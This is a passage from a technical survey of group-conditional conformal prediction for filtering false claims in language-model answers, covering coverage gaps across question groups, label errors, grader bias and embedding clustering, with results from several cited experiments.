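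The team can then compare the grouping with random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. It keeps the threshold and the grades fixed, shuffles the group labels among the test questions and records the lowest group coverage. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how low the worst group's coverage tends to be when the labels are random. If only ten shuffles produce coverage as low as the real worst group's, chance is a poor explanation for that group's low coverage.

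Shuffling the group labels accounts for unequal group sizes and for the number of groups. It also removes luck in the calibration set from the comparison, because a threshold that happens to be too low reduces coverage under both the real and the shuffled labels. If groups overlap, all of a question's labels should move together. Paraphrases of the same question should also stay together, since their successes and failures are not independent.

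This comparison can show that a grouping matters without showing which groups fail. Identifying those groups requires an interval around each group's observed coverage. For one group of 100 questions with coverage near 0.90, a 95% interval extends about 6 percentage points either way. For 20 such groups, a simple correction widens each interval to about 9 points either way, so that all 20 contain their group's true coverage with 95% probability.

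For large collections of groups, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides a more refined method, which repeatedly resamples the test data to find a margin that works for all groups simultaneously. The paper applies it to a conformal predictor with a 90% target on simulated data, where each input is a number between 0 and 5 and the groups are 1,275 overlapping intervals of inputs. With 95% confidence, no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and none of length 2 below 83.0%.

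A team that only wants a list of suspicious groups can accept a weaker assurance that a limited proportion of the listed groups are there by mistake. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. With 20 groups and a tolerated proportion of 10%, the procedure sorts the groups' p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of 0.005k. It flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. The group with coverage of 0.83 has a p-value of 0.02, so it would not be flagged on its own, but it would be if three other groups had smaller p-values.

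With enough data, even a shortfall of half a percentage point is statistically detectable, so the team should also decide how large a gap matters. In an audit of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, Cherian and Candès looked for demographic groups whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average.

Cutting numerical features into groups wastes information. Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict from a question's features whether its output will be right, and they evaluate the predictions on questions held out of training. If coverage is 0.90 everywhere, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 0.90 in the long run. If two equally common groups instead have coverage 0.95 and 0.85, always predicting 0.90 gives an average squared error of 0.0900, while predicting each group's own coverage gives 0.0875. The improvement of 0.0025 is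 0.05², the squared distance between each group's coverage and the 0.90 target.

In the simulation with eight features, a version of this method for absolute distances estimated the average deviation at 9.1 points, close to the true 9.8. It estimated about zero for the predictions with no failure. A weak classifier can understate a deviation but, apart from sampling error, cannot produce a false one. The experiments used tables of numbers and categories, not text. To compare conditioning variables for a language model, a team could train one classifier on each variable and see which classifier's predictions improve most on the constant.

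The team should also test a grouping at several values of α, because curves that are apart at one threshold may meet at another. Finally, it should measure how much text separate thresholds would remove by holding the confidence score fixed and comparing each group's retention under the shared threshold and under separate ones. Random groups are a helpful baseline here too, because any change in retention they produce comes from splitting the calibration data. If a weak group reaches 90% coverage only because the filter now returns blank answers, the grouping has found a real failure that a different threshold cannot usefully fix.

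### The same answers under different groupings

Noh and colleagues tested a system, MACI, that combines three language models' ratings of each claim and sets a threshold for each group. As a baseline, they ran Mohri and Hashimoto's single-threshold filter on the same answers and reported its coverage under two different groupings for each of three datasets, so the groupings can be compared directly. The baseline matters more here because its threshold does not depend on the groups, so its coverage in each group estimates F_g(t).

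Each dataset has 2,000 answers, 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and the results are averages over 30 trials. The medical answers and the biographies come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations old, so the gaps may differ in size for current systems. The same model graded the claims by comparing them with a reference answer for medical questions and with retrieved Wikipedia passages for biographies. The third dataset, ExpertQA, contains questions written by 484 specialists, who also checked the answers of six language models.

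Noh and colleagues sorted the medical questions by intent, using key phrases in the prompt. Phrases like "what is" mark a request for information, "what does it mean" a request for interpretation, and "can I take" a request for advice on what to do. They sorted biographies by total views of the person's Wikipedia page, a measure of how well known the person is. ExpertQA questions fall into three broad domains based on the academic field recorded in the dataset: biology and medicine, technology and science, and everything else.

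They also applied the same "false-claim risk" index, computed from the text, to all three datasets. Long answers, lists, numbers and absolute words such as "always", "never" and "cure" raise the index, while phrases that point to evidence, such as "according to", lower it. The index uses the model's answer as well as the question, so "high risk" describes a particular answer rather than a kind of question.

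These are the results at a target of 0.80. The accuracy column comes from a separate test in which a filter called SelfCheck kept 95% to 98% of the claims, so the share of fully correct answers is close to the share without filtering.

| Answers and grouping | Groups, in order | Approximate accuracy before filtering | Coverage with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, by intent | information, interpretation, action | 0.49, 0.54, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 |
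| Medical, by risk index | low, medium, high | 0.64, 0.56, 0.41 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.73 |
| Biographies, by page views | low, medium, high | 0.11, 0.13, 0.11 | 0.74, 0.84, 0.85 |
| Biographies, by risk index | low, medium, high | 0.19, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 |

On medical questions, coverage is almost the same across groups based on intent, but grouping by the index finds a group with an error rate of 27% instead of the promised 20%. On biographies, coverage is the same in all three index groups, but grouping by page views shows that the error rate is 26% for the least-known people.

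Accuracy would have been a poor guide to these results. It varies by 15 points across the types of medical intent, where coverage is level, and hardly varies across page views, where coverage differs by 11 points. The two factors in the earlier formula explain why. About 89% of the biographies contain a false claim in both the least-viewed and most-viewed groups, but a false claim survives the filter in about 29% of the faulty biographies in the least-viewed group and 17% of those in the most-viewed group. The model's errors about obscure people are more likely to carry high confidence. With medical intent, the two factors offset each other because answers to requests for advice contain errors less often than answers to requests for information, but their errors survive the filter more often.

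The table of results has no intervals or group sizes, so a rough calculation has to replace the shuffle test. The averages are consistent with three groups of about equal size, or about 670 answers each. If the 30 trials together tested every answer, the worst of three random groups would have coverage of about 0.79 on average, the same as the worst intent group. If all the trials used the same 500 test answers, the worst random group would average about 0.77. The values of 0.73 and 0.74 are well below both averages, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

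The public code for the experiments, MLAI-Yonsei's *MACI*, includes the index as a grouping option and has instructions for the medical and biography data, so other researchers could run the shuffle test on both. They should also check the grading by hand, because a short Wikipedia page may not confirm a true claim about an obscure person, and the automated grader would then wrongly count the claim as an error.

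It is unclear why the index works on one dataset and not the other, but answer length may explain it. The index rises with length, and a filter that judges claims one at a time should fail more often on long answers. The biographies were all meant to be short, so their lengths may vary less than those of the medical answers. A rule that finds a weak group in one dataset can be useless in another, even when the same model wrote the answers.

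#### What happens at stricter targets

The gaps shrink as the target rises:

| Coverage with one threshold | Target 0.80 | Target 0.90 | Target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, low-risk answers | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Medical, high-risk answers | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Biographies, most-viewed people | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Biographies, least-viewed people | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across the types of medical intent, coverage never varies by more than two points at any target.

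Some of the shrinkage is unavoidable because every curve approaches 1 as the filter becomes stricter, so error rates give a clearer comparison. High-risk medical answers fail about 1.7 times as often as low-risk ones at a target of 0.80, and about twice as often at 0.90 and 0.95, although rounding makes the last ratio imprecise. The medical failure therefore persists in relative terms, while the ratio for biographies falls from 1.7 to 1.4 and then 1.2.

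The medium-risk medical answers show why one value of α is not enough to test a grouping. At a target of 0.80, their coverage is 0.83, close to the low-risk group's 0.84. At 0.90, it is 0.89, close to the high-risk group's 0.88. A team that wanted only two groups would therefore combine the medium-risk answers with the low-risk ones at a target of 0.80, but with the high-risk ones at 0.90.

The near-equality at 0.95 is also not very reassuring, because most of the filtered biographies must be blank, and blanks count as covered for famous and obscure people alike. An average biography in this dataset has 27 claims, and the filter keeps 1% of them, or about one claim for every four biographies. Even at a target of 0.80, the filter keeps only 2% of the claims in biographies and 6% in medical answers. These curves describe a very strict filter, and a better confidence score with a looser threshold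 might show different gaps.

A team that changes its confidence score or its threshold rule has to test its groupings again, because the change can open gaps between groups. Noh and colleagues ran a second baseline, the feature-based method of Cherian and colleagues, with a fixed target of 0.80. On the medical questions, it narrowed the gap between risk groups, with coverage of 0.83, 0.81 and 0.78. But across the types of intent, its coverage was 0.76 for information, 0.84 for interpretation and 0.85 for action, a gap of nine points where the single threshold had almost none. Noh and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of capturing such groups with a linear function of simple features.

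#### The ExpertQA results

On ExpertQA, the single-threshold filter has overall coverage of 0.91 and retention of 0.13 whether the target is 0.80, 0.90 or 0.95, so the threshold evidently hardly moves. Ties could produce this pattern. If many false claims share the highest possible confidence score, no threshold within the range of the scores can remove them, and coverage cannot rise further. The method of Cherian and colleagues also has the same coverage, 0.85, at all three targets.

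The results still allow one usable comparison, at the threshold where the filter is stuck. In the columns for the 0.80 target, coverage is 0.95, 0.91 and 0.87 for low, medium and high risk, and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 for the three domains. The index separates the answers better than the domain does, since error rates range from 5% to 13% across the risk groups and from 8% to 10% across the domains.

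The other two targets do not confirm this finding, because they repeat the same measurement with almost the same threshold. Readers also cannot infer from these figures how the groups would compare if the filter actually operated at 80% or 95%. The high-risk group has the same coverage, 0.87, at the 0.80 and 0.90 targets, so it meets the first and misses the second only because the target changed.

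#### What separate thresholds cost

MACI's separate thresholds brought coverage to between 0.79 and 0.80 in all three medical risk groups, against a target of 0.80. MACI kept 78% of the claims in low-risk answers, 70% in medium-risk answers and 64% in high-risk answers. On biographies, it kept 36% of the claims about the least-viewed people and 51% of those about the most-viewed. In both datasets, the group that the single threshold undercovered lost the most text.

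MACI's retention is far higher than the single-threshold filter's 6% and 2%, but the difference can't be attributed to the grouping, because MACI also uses different confidence ratings and combines them by multiplication. When Noh and colleagues gave both methods the same ratings, MACI still kept 58% to 71% of the claims in the medical risk groups. The two methods still differed in both the grouping and how they combined the ratings, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the groups. Comparing MACI with a version that uses one threshold for all questions would have isolated it.

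Noh and colleagues also divided answers into 24 groups by the risk index. Over 100 runs, average coverage in each group was close to the target, but it varied widely from run to run. Merging similar groups reduced this variation but weakened the guarantee. If the data were split as before and the groups were equally large, each had about 62 calibration answers and 21 test answers. With 62 calibration answers and a 90% target, a group's true coverage varies with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Measuring it on 21 answers adds an error of 6 to 7 points. With groups this small, most of the variation in measured coverage comes from measuring it on so few test answers rather than from the thresholds.

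## Annotated topic, domain and source labels

Many collections of questions come with labels that people assigned for some other purpose, such as filing exam questions by subject. Using these labels requires no new labeling, and readers understand most of them immediately. The labels also existed before anyone graded the model's answers, so the calibration grades can't have influenced them. But nobody designed them to separate questions with high coverage from those with low coverage, and they often do this poorly.

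### Where labels come from and who assigns them

These labels most often come from benchmark metadata. Every question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, has one subject label, such as anatomy. Other datasets start with a topic and build the question around it. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had models write about eight kinds of subject, including biographies, cities, inventions and landmarks. For questions about people, researchers can look up properties such as citizenship in Wikidata, a public database of facts. When a dataset pools several older collections, the original collection's name can also serve as a label.

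Sometimes the metadata has no useful label. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) wanted to group the science questions of the ARC benchmark by subject, but the version they loaded has no subject field, so all 1,172 questions went into a single "science" domain.

A new question has no metadata, so it has to be labeled. The user could pick a topic from a menu, or the setting could determine it, as when a pharmacy's chatbot treats every question as being about medicines. For a question about a person, a program could find the matching Wikidata entry, if there is one. Otherwise a model has to classify the question. Benchmark experiments avoid this step because the calibration and test questions get their labels from the same file. Rubashevskii and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they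 say that two of their baselines require the category of the test prompt.

### Wrong labels and questions with two topics

Suppose 1,000 new questions include 900 about medicine and 100 about sport. With correct labels, separate thresholds give both topics 90% coverage. Medical questions need the stricter filter, and under the sport threshold their coverage would be only 75%. Now suppose a classifier mistakes 10% of the medical questions for sport. These 90 questions join the 100 real sport questions, and coverage among everything labeled "sport" is

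(100 × 0.90 + 90 × 0.75)/190 = 0.83.

The classifier labels nine in ten medical questions correctly, yet almost half the questions it labels "sport" are medical. The errors mainly affect the smaller label, and coverage across all the medical questions hardly changes, at 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.885.

The guarantee fails here because the team sets the thresholds with human labels but chooses among them with the classifier's labels. If the team runs the same classifier on the calibration questions, the calibration and new "sport" groups have the same mixture of questions, and coverage for the new group returns to at least 90%. The guarantee then applies to all questions that the classifier labels as sport taken together, so the medical questions among them can still have lower coverage.

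How much a wrong label reduces coverage also depends on which topics the classifier confuses. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For every model, coverage fell well below the 90% target for some pairs. Confusing two subjects that need the same threshold does not reduce coverage, so a classifier's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how much coverage its errors will lose.

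A question about the history of vaccination belongs to both history and medicine. Methods for overlapping groups can handle questions that fit two topics, but they need calibration questions with both labels, and a benchmark that files each question under one subject doesn't provide them. If the calibration set lists such questions only under history and the deployed system gives them both labels, the system labels new questions by a different rule from the one used for calibration. The team then has to relabel the calibration set or make the system follow the benchmark's convention, even if it is arbitrary.

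### The medical experiment

Cherian and colleagues included source labels in the threshold function for their medical experiment. The answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the data remain in use. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), for example, uses the same graded answers to test a different error measure.

The questions come from MedLFQA, a dataset that Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, assembled from four older collections. One of these, K-QA, has two parts, which makes five source groups:

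| Source | Questions | Author of the reference answers | Average length of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,077 | GPT-4 | 118.8 |
| K-QA Silver | 904 | GPT-4 | 99.9 |
| MedicationQA | 666 | medical experts | 55.5 |
| K-QA Golden | 201 | physicians | 88.5 |
| LiveQA | 100 | medical experts | 82.8 |

These labels mix several properties. HealthSearchQA contains consumer health questions, K-QA contains questions that patients asked on a clinical platform, and MedicationQA is about drugs. The sources therefore differ in subject, audience and, as the table shows, who wrote the answers used for grading.

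The threshold function used an indicator for each source, a constant, the lengths of the question and the answer, and the mean and standard deviation of the claims' confidence scores. The paper's text and captions report retention by source but not coverage by source. The experiment therefore shows how to include source labels, but not whether a single threshold would have failed for any of the five sources.

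The smallest sources would have been hard to assess anyway. If the sources had the same shares in the experiment as in MedLFQA, the 500 test questions included about ten from LiveQA. With true coverage of 0.90, the observed coverage of ten questions has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The calibration set of 2,354 questions would have contained about 48 from LiveQA. For five groups and no other features, the upper bound from Gibbs and colleagues allows coverage to exceed the target by 5/48, or about 10 percentage points. At a 90% target, the filter could therefore delete enough from LiveQA answers to reach 100% coverage without violating the bound.

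### Gaps that come from the grading

GPT-3.5-Turbo also graded the claims in this experiment, by judging whether the reference answer substantiated each one. A true claim therefore counts as false if the reference doesn't mention it, which is more likely when the reference is short. The grader can also accept a false claim because the reference contains the same mistake. This seems more likely when another language model wrote the reference, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Both effects would make answers look better in HealthSearchQA and K-QA Silver, where GPT-4 wrote the references and they are longest.

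A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the filter keeps three claims per answer, and in both groups 90% of filtered answers are really free of false claims. In one group, the reference fails to support a true claim 1% of the time, and in the other 5% of the time. If these failures are independent and the grader never passes a false claim, measured coverage is

0.90 × 0.99³ = 0.87 in the first group and 0.90 × 0.95³ = 0.77 in the second.

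A ten-point gap appears even though the model is equally reliable in both groups. Separate thresholds would then do harm by giving the second group a stricter filter, which would delete true claims only because that group's references are less complete. The conformal guarantee would still hold, since it applies only to coverage as the grader measures it.

Jeong and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references by having three medical experts compare them with the physicians' answers to K-QA Golden questions. The experts judged GPT-4's answers better on several criteria, including that they omitted less of the important information. This is a good reason to use GPT-4's answers as references. It also makes the grading problem more plausible, because a more complete reference will support more of the true claims in an answer.

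To test whether the source of the references affects coverage, a team could grade the claims in a model's answers to the K-QA Golden questions twice, once against the physicians' references and once against GPT-4's, keeping the answers and the threshold fixed. Any difference in coverage would then come from the references. Comparing the Golden and Silver questions is less convincing because the questions that physicians answered may not be a random sample of the whole set.

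The problem extends to other groupings of the same data. Noh and colleagues also graded medical answers against MedLFQA references. If requests for advice, or questions that tend to get long answers, are more common in one source than in another, coverage in Noh and colleagues' intent and risk groups partly reflects who wrote the references.

### Biographies in 77 groups

Liu and Wu tested far more labels than Cherian and colleagues, and theirs overlap. They collected 8,541 people who appear in Natural Questions, either in a short answer or in the accompanying Wikipedia article, and who have a Wikidata entry. Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, two small models that are now old, wrote a biography of each. Five attributes define the groups:

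- the number of Wikidata properties recorded for the person, as a proxy for how much information is available online (under 25, 25 to 49, 50 to 99, or 100 and more)
- nationality, in four regions: Asia and the Pacific, Europe and the Middle East, North America, and Latin America and Africa
- sex or gender, as Wikidata records it
- whether the entry lists a sport, which stands for playing professionally
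- whether the entry links to IMDb, a film and television database

Liu and Wu grouped people by single attributes and pairs of attributes, then dropped any group that made up less than 5% of the test set, which left 77 groups. They used 80% of the people for calibration and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

Overall coverage was almost exactly on target for every method. Within groups, the average miss reached 10 percentage points in some settings. This average counts both excess coverage and undercoverage, and it includes sampling error. The smallest groups had about 85 test people. With true coverage of 0.90, measured coverage in a group that size would miss the target by 2.6 points on average through chance alone, compared with 1.2 points in a group of 400.

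Liu and Wu then supplied the group labels to two kinds of method. One started from a single threshold and repeatedly corrected the worst group. The other was a quantile regression on the claims' confidence scores, with and without group indicators. The following errors are in percentage points at a 90% target, before and after adding the labels:

| Model and method | Five most improved groups | Five least improved groups |
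|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, single threshold with corrections | 3.3 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Mistral, single threshold with corrections | 3.6 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Llama 2, regression | 5.8 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 2.7 |
| Mistral, regression | 7.3 → 1.7 | 2.0 → 3.0 |

The labels helped the most improved groups more than they hurt the least improved ones. Chance exaggerates both columns, because Liu and Wu picked the groups by how much they changed on the test data. For the single threshold, most of these errors are close to what chance would produce in small groups. The regression results are more convincing. Across all of Mistral's biographies of people with few Wikidata properties, the regression missed the target by 6.6 points without the labels and by 1.2 points with them.

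The regression without labels also did worse than the single threshold when each was judged on its own weakest groups. Its threshold varied from answer to answer with the confidence scores, but this still left a large failure among little-documented people.

The most useful of these annotated labels is the number of Wikidata properties, which measures how well documented a person is. Alone or in a pair, it defines 18 of the 20 groups in the four lists of most improved groups. All ten groups from the regression consist of people with few properties. Nationality and gender appear only in combination with the number of properties. Among Mistral's biographies of women, the single threshold missed the target by only 1.4 points, about what chance would produce in a group of a few hundred, and the corrections increased the miss to 1.9 points.

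Adding the labels to repair coverage barely changed the share of biographies that kept at least one claim, or the number of claims per biography. The regression used indicators only for single attributes, so the theory gave no guarantee for pairs of attributes, such as people with few properties who don't play sport, but coverage improved for several of these pairs.

When Liu and Wu repeated the experiment on an older set of 683 people, the labels brought no improvement. They used 546 people for calibration and 137 for testing, so a group at the 5% minimum would have had about seven test people, too few to measure an improvement even if the labels produced one.

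Grading may be an explanation here too. Llama 2 7B Chat checked each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages, and another language model's estimates supplemented its verdicts. People with few Wikidata properties probably tend to have short Wikipedia articles, so rejected claims about them need the same hand check as those about the least-viewed people. The nationality groups need this check too, because English Wikipedia may cover some regions more thoroughly than others.

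### Subjects and categories on newer models

More recently, Rubashevskii and colleagues collected 300 long answers in each of eight categories from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and used GPT-4o to label the claims. In one experiment with Mistral, they calibrated a single threshold on inventions and landmarks together. It reached the target coverage overall but over-covered inventions and under-covered landmarks.

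They chose this pair from the 28 possible among the eight categories because the two categories' conformity scores were distributed very differently. The result therefore shows that a topic gap can occur, but not that such gaps are typical. GPT-4o grades every category, which avoids the mixture of reference authors in the medical data, but its grading accuracy might still differ between inventions and landmarks.

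Rubashevskii and colleagues also calibrated on 16 MMLU exam subjects jointly and then measured coverage in each. This design is useful because it can show whether a shared threshold fails in some subjects. The earlier study they build on could not show this because it calibrated every subject separately.

Salem and colleagues tested domain labels on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Their system answers a multiple-choice question or abstains, and they limit the error rate among the questions it answers. This rate excludes blank answers, which the coverage of a claim filter counts as successes. On ARC, separate thresholds for each domain gave the same results as a single threshold. Qwen3-4B, for example, answered 85% of the questions with an error rate of 7.0% either way. Salem and colleagues infer that a single threshold suits every group when calibration and test questions come from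 the same distribution.

The experiment cannot support that inference because ARC had only one domain, so both methods performed the same calculation. The inference also doesn't hold in general, because a shared threshold can leave gaps between groups even when the distribution doesn't change. MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark that has subject labels, offered little evidence either way. At a 10% error limit, the models mostly abstained from every question, and Llama-3.1-8B still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points in its worst group.

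Their method does show what a stronger promise costs in graded answers. They want 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% in all groups at once, and they divide the 5% risk of failure equally among the groups. If a group has m answered calibration questions and no errors, the upper confidence limit on its error rate is

1 − (0.05/K)^(1/m),

where K is the number of groups. With five groups, m has to be at least 44 to bring this limit down to 10%, and with 15 groups it has to be at least 55. Salem and colleagues keep any group with 30 calibration examples, but with five groups and no errors at all, such a group has a limit of 14%. It can never get a threshold of its own.

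Their system handles this by arranging the groups in a hierarchy. It tries the most specific group first and moves to a broader one if that group has no threshold or the question fails it. This is a sensible way to use detailed labels when some topics have little data, but it weakens the guarantee for each topic. A medical question that fails the medical threshold can still pass the general one. The general guarantee only limits the average error rate over the leftover questions from all subjects, so the error rate on the medical ones may exceed 10%.

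These are all small open models, and neither Rubashevskii and colleagues nor Salem and colleagues tested a model close to the strongest current systems. A larger model may have gaps in different subjects, or smaller gaps.

### How much a topic label can reveal

Broad topics mix easy and hard questions, which hides failures. Suppose that under a shared threshold, coverage is 0.95 for easy questions and 0.80 for hard ones in every subject. If half the questions in law are hard and 30% of those in geography are, coverage is

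0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875 for law and 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905 for geography.

The coverage gap between the subjects is the difference in their shares of hard questions times the difference in coverage between easy and hard questions, or 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. A 15-point failure therefore appears as a three-point gap, which is much harder to detect. For a gap to be twice its standard error, a test would need about 870 questions in each subject, compared with about 37 at each level of difficulty. Separate thresholds for law and geography would remove the three-point gap but leave coverage far lower on hard questions than on easy ones in both subjects.

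This may be why Noh and colleagues found so little with the intent and domain labels they tested. Narrower topics would be less mixed, but each would have fewer calibration questions, and their boundaries would depend even more on convention. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) reports error rates separately for four MMLU subjects: high school biology, anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine. A question about how the heart pumps blood could come from any of them. Liu and Wu's regions group France with Saudi Arabia and Brazil with Nigeria, which could hide a gap between countries.

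An argument for annotated labels is that they give guarantees people can understand and check. A hospital can use its own questions to check a guarantee that 90% of answers about medicines contain no false claim. A guarantee about answers whose average confidence lies between 0.6 and 0.7 would be much less useful to it. Fixing the labels before calibration also prevents a team from redrawing the groups until the results look good, which matters if an outside auditor has to trust the figures.

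Fairness is a separate reason to group by annotated labels. An organization may owe equal reliability to women and men, or to people from different regions, whether or not these labels predict failures better than others do. A small gap between groups is then a useful finding, if the test was large enough to detect a bigger one. But single labels can miss failures at their intersections. In Llama 2's biographies of women with 50 to 99 Wikidata properties, the single threshold missed its target by 3.1 points, and the group corrections reduced this to 1.8 points.

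Such an audit can use a label even if it is unavailable for new questions, because only the test questions need it. For example, a team can compare coverage across the five medical sources, or across genders that an annotator recorded.

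## Embedding clusters and labels assigned by a model

Most questions that people type into a chatbot have no subject label, but a program can still group them by their text. It uses an encoder, a neural network trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Questions on one subject therefore tend to form a cluster, and each cluster can have its own threshold without anyone drawing up a list of topics. But the clusters depend on which texts the encoder gives similar embeddings, and this may have little to do with where the answering model fails.

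### How clustering produces a threshold

The encoder converts each question into an embedding, a vector typically of a few hundred numbers. The team chooses the number of clusters, K. The k-means algorithm then picks K starting points, called centers, usually at random. It assigns each question to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its questions, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The split conformal procedure then computes each cluster's threshold from the calibration questions in that cluster. For a new question, the system computes the embedding, finds the nearest center and applies that cluster's threshold.

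The team should run k-means on questions outside the calibration set, because calibration questions would otherwise influence the centers and new questions would not. Using calibration questions should have little effect on coverage in a cluster of 150, where one question moves the center by only 1/150 of its distance from the average of the others. The effect can be large in a tiny cluster, and if a cluster has only one question, the center is that question's embedding. K-means needs no grades, so the team can use any ungraded questions it has.

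Once the cluster centers are fixed, coverage is at least 1 − α in every cluster, even if the clusters look odd. However, the clusters may not be useful.

### What the clusters depend on

A larger K gives narrower clusters but less reliable thresholds. With 3,000 calibration questions in clusters of equal size and a 90% target, the trade-off looks like this:

| Clusters | Calibration questions in each | Standard deviation of a cluster's long-run coverage |
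|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 150 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 30 | 5.2 points |

A common way to choose K is the silhouette score. For each question, let a be its average distance to the other questions in its cluster, and b its average distance to the questions in the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a)/max(a, b),

which is close to 1 if the question sits in a compact, well-separated cluster and close to 0 if it lies on a boundary. The team averages the score over all questions for several values of K and picks the K with the highest average. Because the score uses no grades, it cannot leak them. For the same reason, it contains no information about coverage. If the questions divide cleanly into law and geography, and each subject has the same mix of easy and hard questions, the silhouette score will favor two clusters with identical coverage.

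K-means can settle on different cluster centers depending on its random start. Suppose a new question falls in a cluster with a threshold of 0.62 after one run and 0.75 after another. A claim with confidence 0.70 is then kept in the answer after the first run and removed after the second. Both runs satisfy their guarantees, but for different clusters. A team should save the centers it used. It can also repeat k-means from 20 or so starts and check how often two questions that share a cluster in one run share one in the others. If it keeps the run with the best calibration results, it loses the guarantee because it has used the calibration grades to choose the groups.

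Changing the encoder also changes the clusters. Encoders learn similarity from different examples, so one may group questions by subject while another groups them more by length or phrasing. Clusters also have no names, so someone might read the questions closest to a cluster's center and call it "European history". But the coverage guarantee is for the whole cluster, which may include questions about Asian history or European art.

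### Similar questions with different error rates

"Where was Marie Curie born?" and the same question about an obscure chemist differ only in the name, so an encoder is likely to place them close together. Yet a model that answers the first correctly may make up an answer to the second. An arithmetic problem and a question about a capital city may be equally easy for a model, although an encoder puts them far apart. Like broad topics, clusters that each mix easy and hard questions hide the failures on the hard ones, as in the simulation by Braun and colleagues.

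Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold for Llama-2-7B on exam questions from all 16 of their MMLU subjects. The threshold over-covered professional medicine and under-covered clinical knowledge. These two subjects are close in meaning, so a coarse clustering could easily merge them, and their deviations from the target coverage would then partly cancel.

Clusters built from questions alone are also the same for every model, but different models fail on different questions. In another experiment, Rubashevskii and colleagues applied a single threshold with an 80% coverage target to long answers on eight kinds of subject. Coverage for artworks was 75% with Mistral 7B and 65% with Gemma 3 12B. For cities the order was reversed, with 79% for Mistral and 86% for Gemma, so no fixed set of clusters can match both models' weak spots equally well.

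### Clusters on seven multiple-choice benchmarks

In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) compared cluster-dependent thresholds with a single threshold on five general and two medical benchmarks. They used 10,000 questions from each benchmark, including 3,000 for calibration and 3,000 for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage. Each question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", and the system returns a set of options that should contain the correct one and be as small as possible. In the main method, a small trained network takes as input the internal states of the answering model, Qwen3-8B, for six paraphrases of each question, and the confidence score is the average of the network's predictions.

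Xin and colleagues embedded each question together with its context using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose encoder. They then ran k-means on the calibration questions to form the clusters. Running it on their 4,000 training questions instead would have avoided the asymmetry described above.

They turned the clusters into features in two ways. On the medical benchmarks, they fixed the number of clusters, K, at 20 and used one-hot membership, so each question has 20 features, with a 1 for its own cluster and a 0 for each of the others. Each cluster then has its own threshold and guarantee.

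On the general benchmarks, Xin and colleagues chose K using the silhouette score and used a question's distances to its three nearest cluster centers as features. The threshold then depends on where a question lies within its cluster as well as on which cluster it belongs to. But distances are numerical, so using them guarantees certain weighted averages of coverage, not coverage in any particular cluster. Xin and colleagues state a guarantee for each cluster, which follows from one-hot membership but not from distances. Their results cannot show whether one-hot membership or distances work better, because they used the two on different benchmarks and also changed other clustering settings.

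These are the results for the main method on questions in their original wording:

| Benchmark | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, clusters | Options per set, one threshold | Options per set, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.9% | 91.0% | 2.05 | 2.29 |
| CosmosQA | 91.3% | 91.6% | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| HellaSwag | 90.5% | 92.0% | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| HaluDial | 92.7% | 92.9% | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| HaluSum | 95.1% | 95.6% | 1.00 | 1.24 |
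| MedMCQA | 90.0% | 89.6% | 2.23 | 2.47 |
| MedQA | 91.7% | 91.8% | 3.34 | 3.43 |

Clustering made the sets 3% to 26% larger across all seven benchmarks, while overall coverage changed little on most of them. But with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-small on MMLU, the sets stayed almost the same size. The increase on MMLU was much larger with Qwen3-8B's raw probabilities as the confidence score. Clustering raised the average set from 2.18 to 3.58 options and coverage from 89.6% to 94.5%, well above the target.

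The experiment doesn't show that clustering made coverage more even, which could have justified the larger sets. Xin and colleagues plot coverage by cluster for CosmosQA, HaluDial, MMLU and HaluSum. They report that coverage stays near 90% with their score, is too high with two baseline scores, and varies more between clusters with two others. All of these plots use cluster-dependent thresholds, so they compare confidence scores with one another but don't compare clustering with a single threshold. If coverage was already even across the clusters under a single threshold, clustering only made the sets larger.

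#### How even coverage was across clusters

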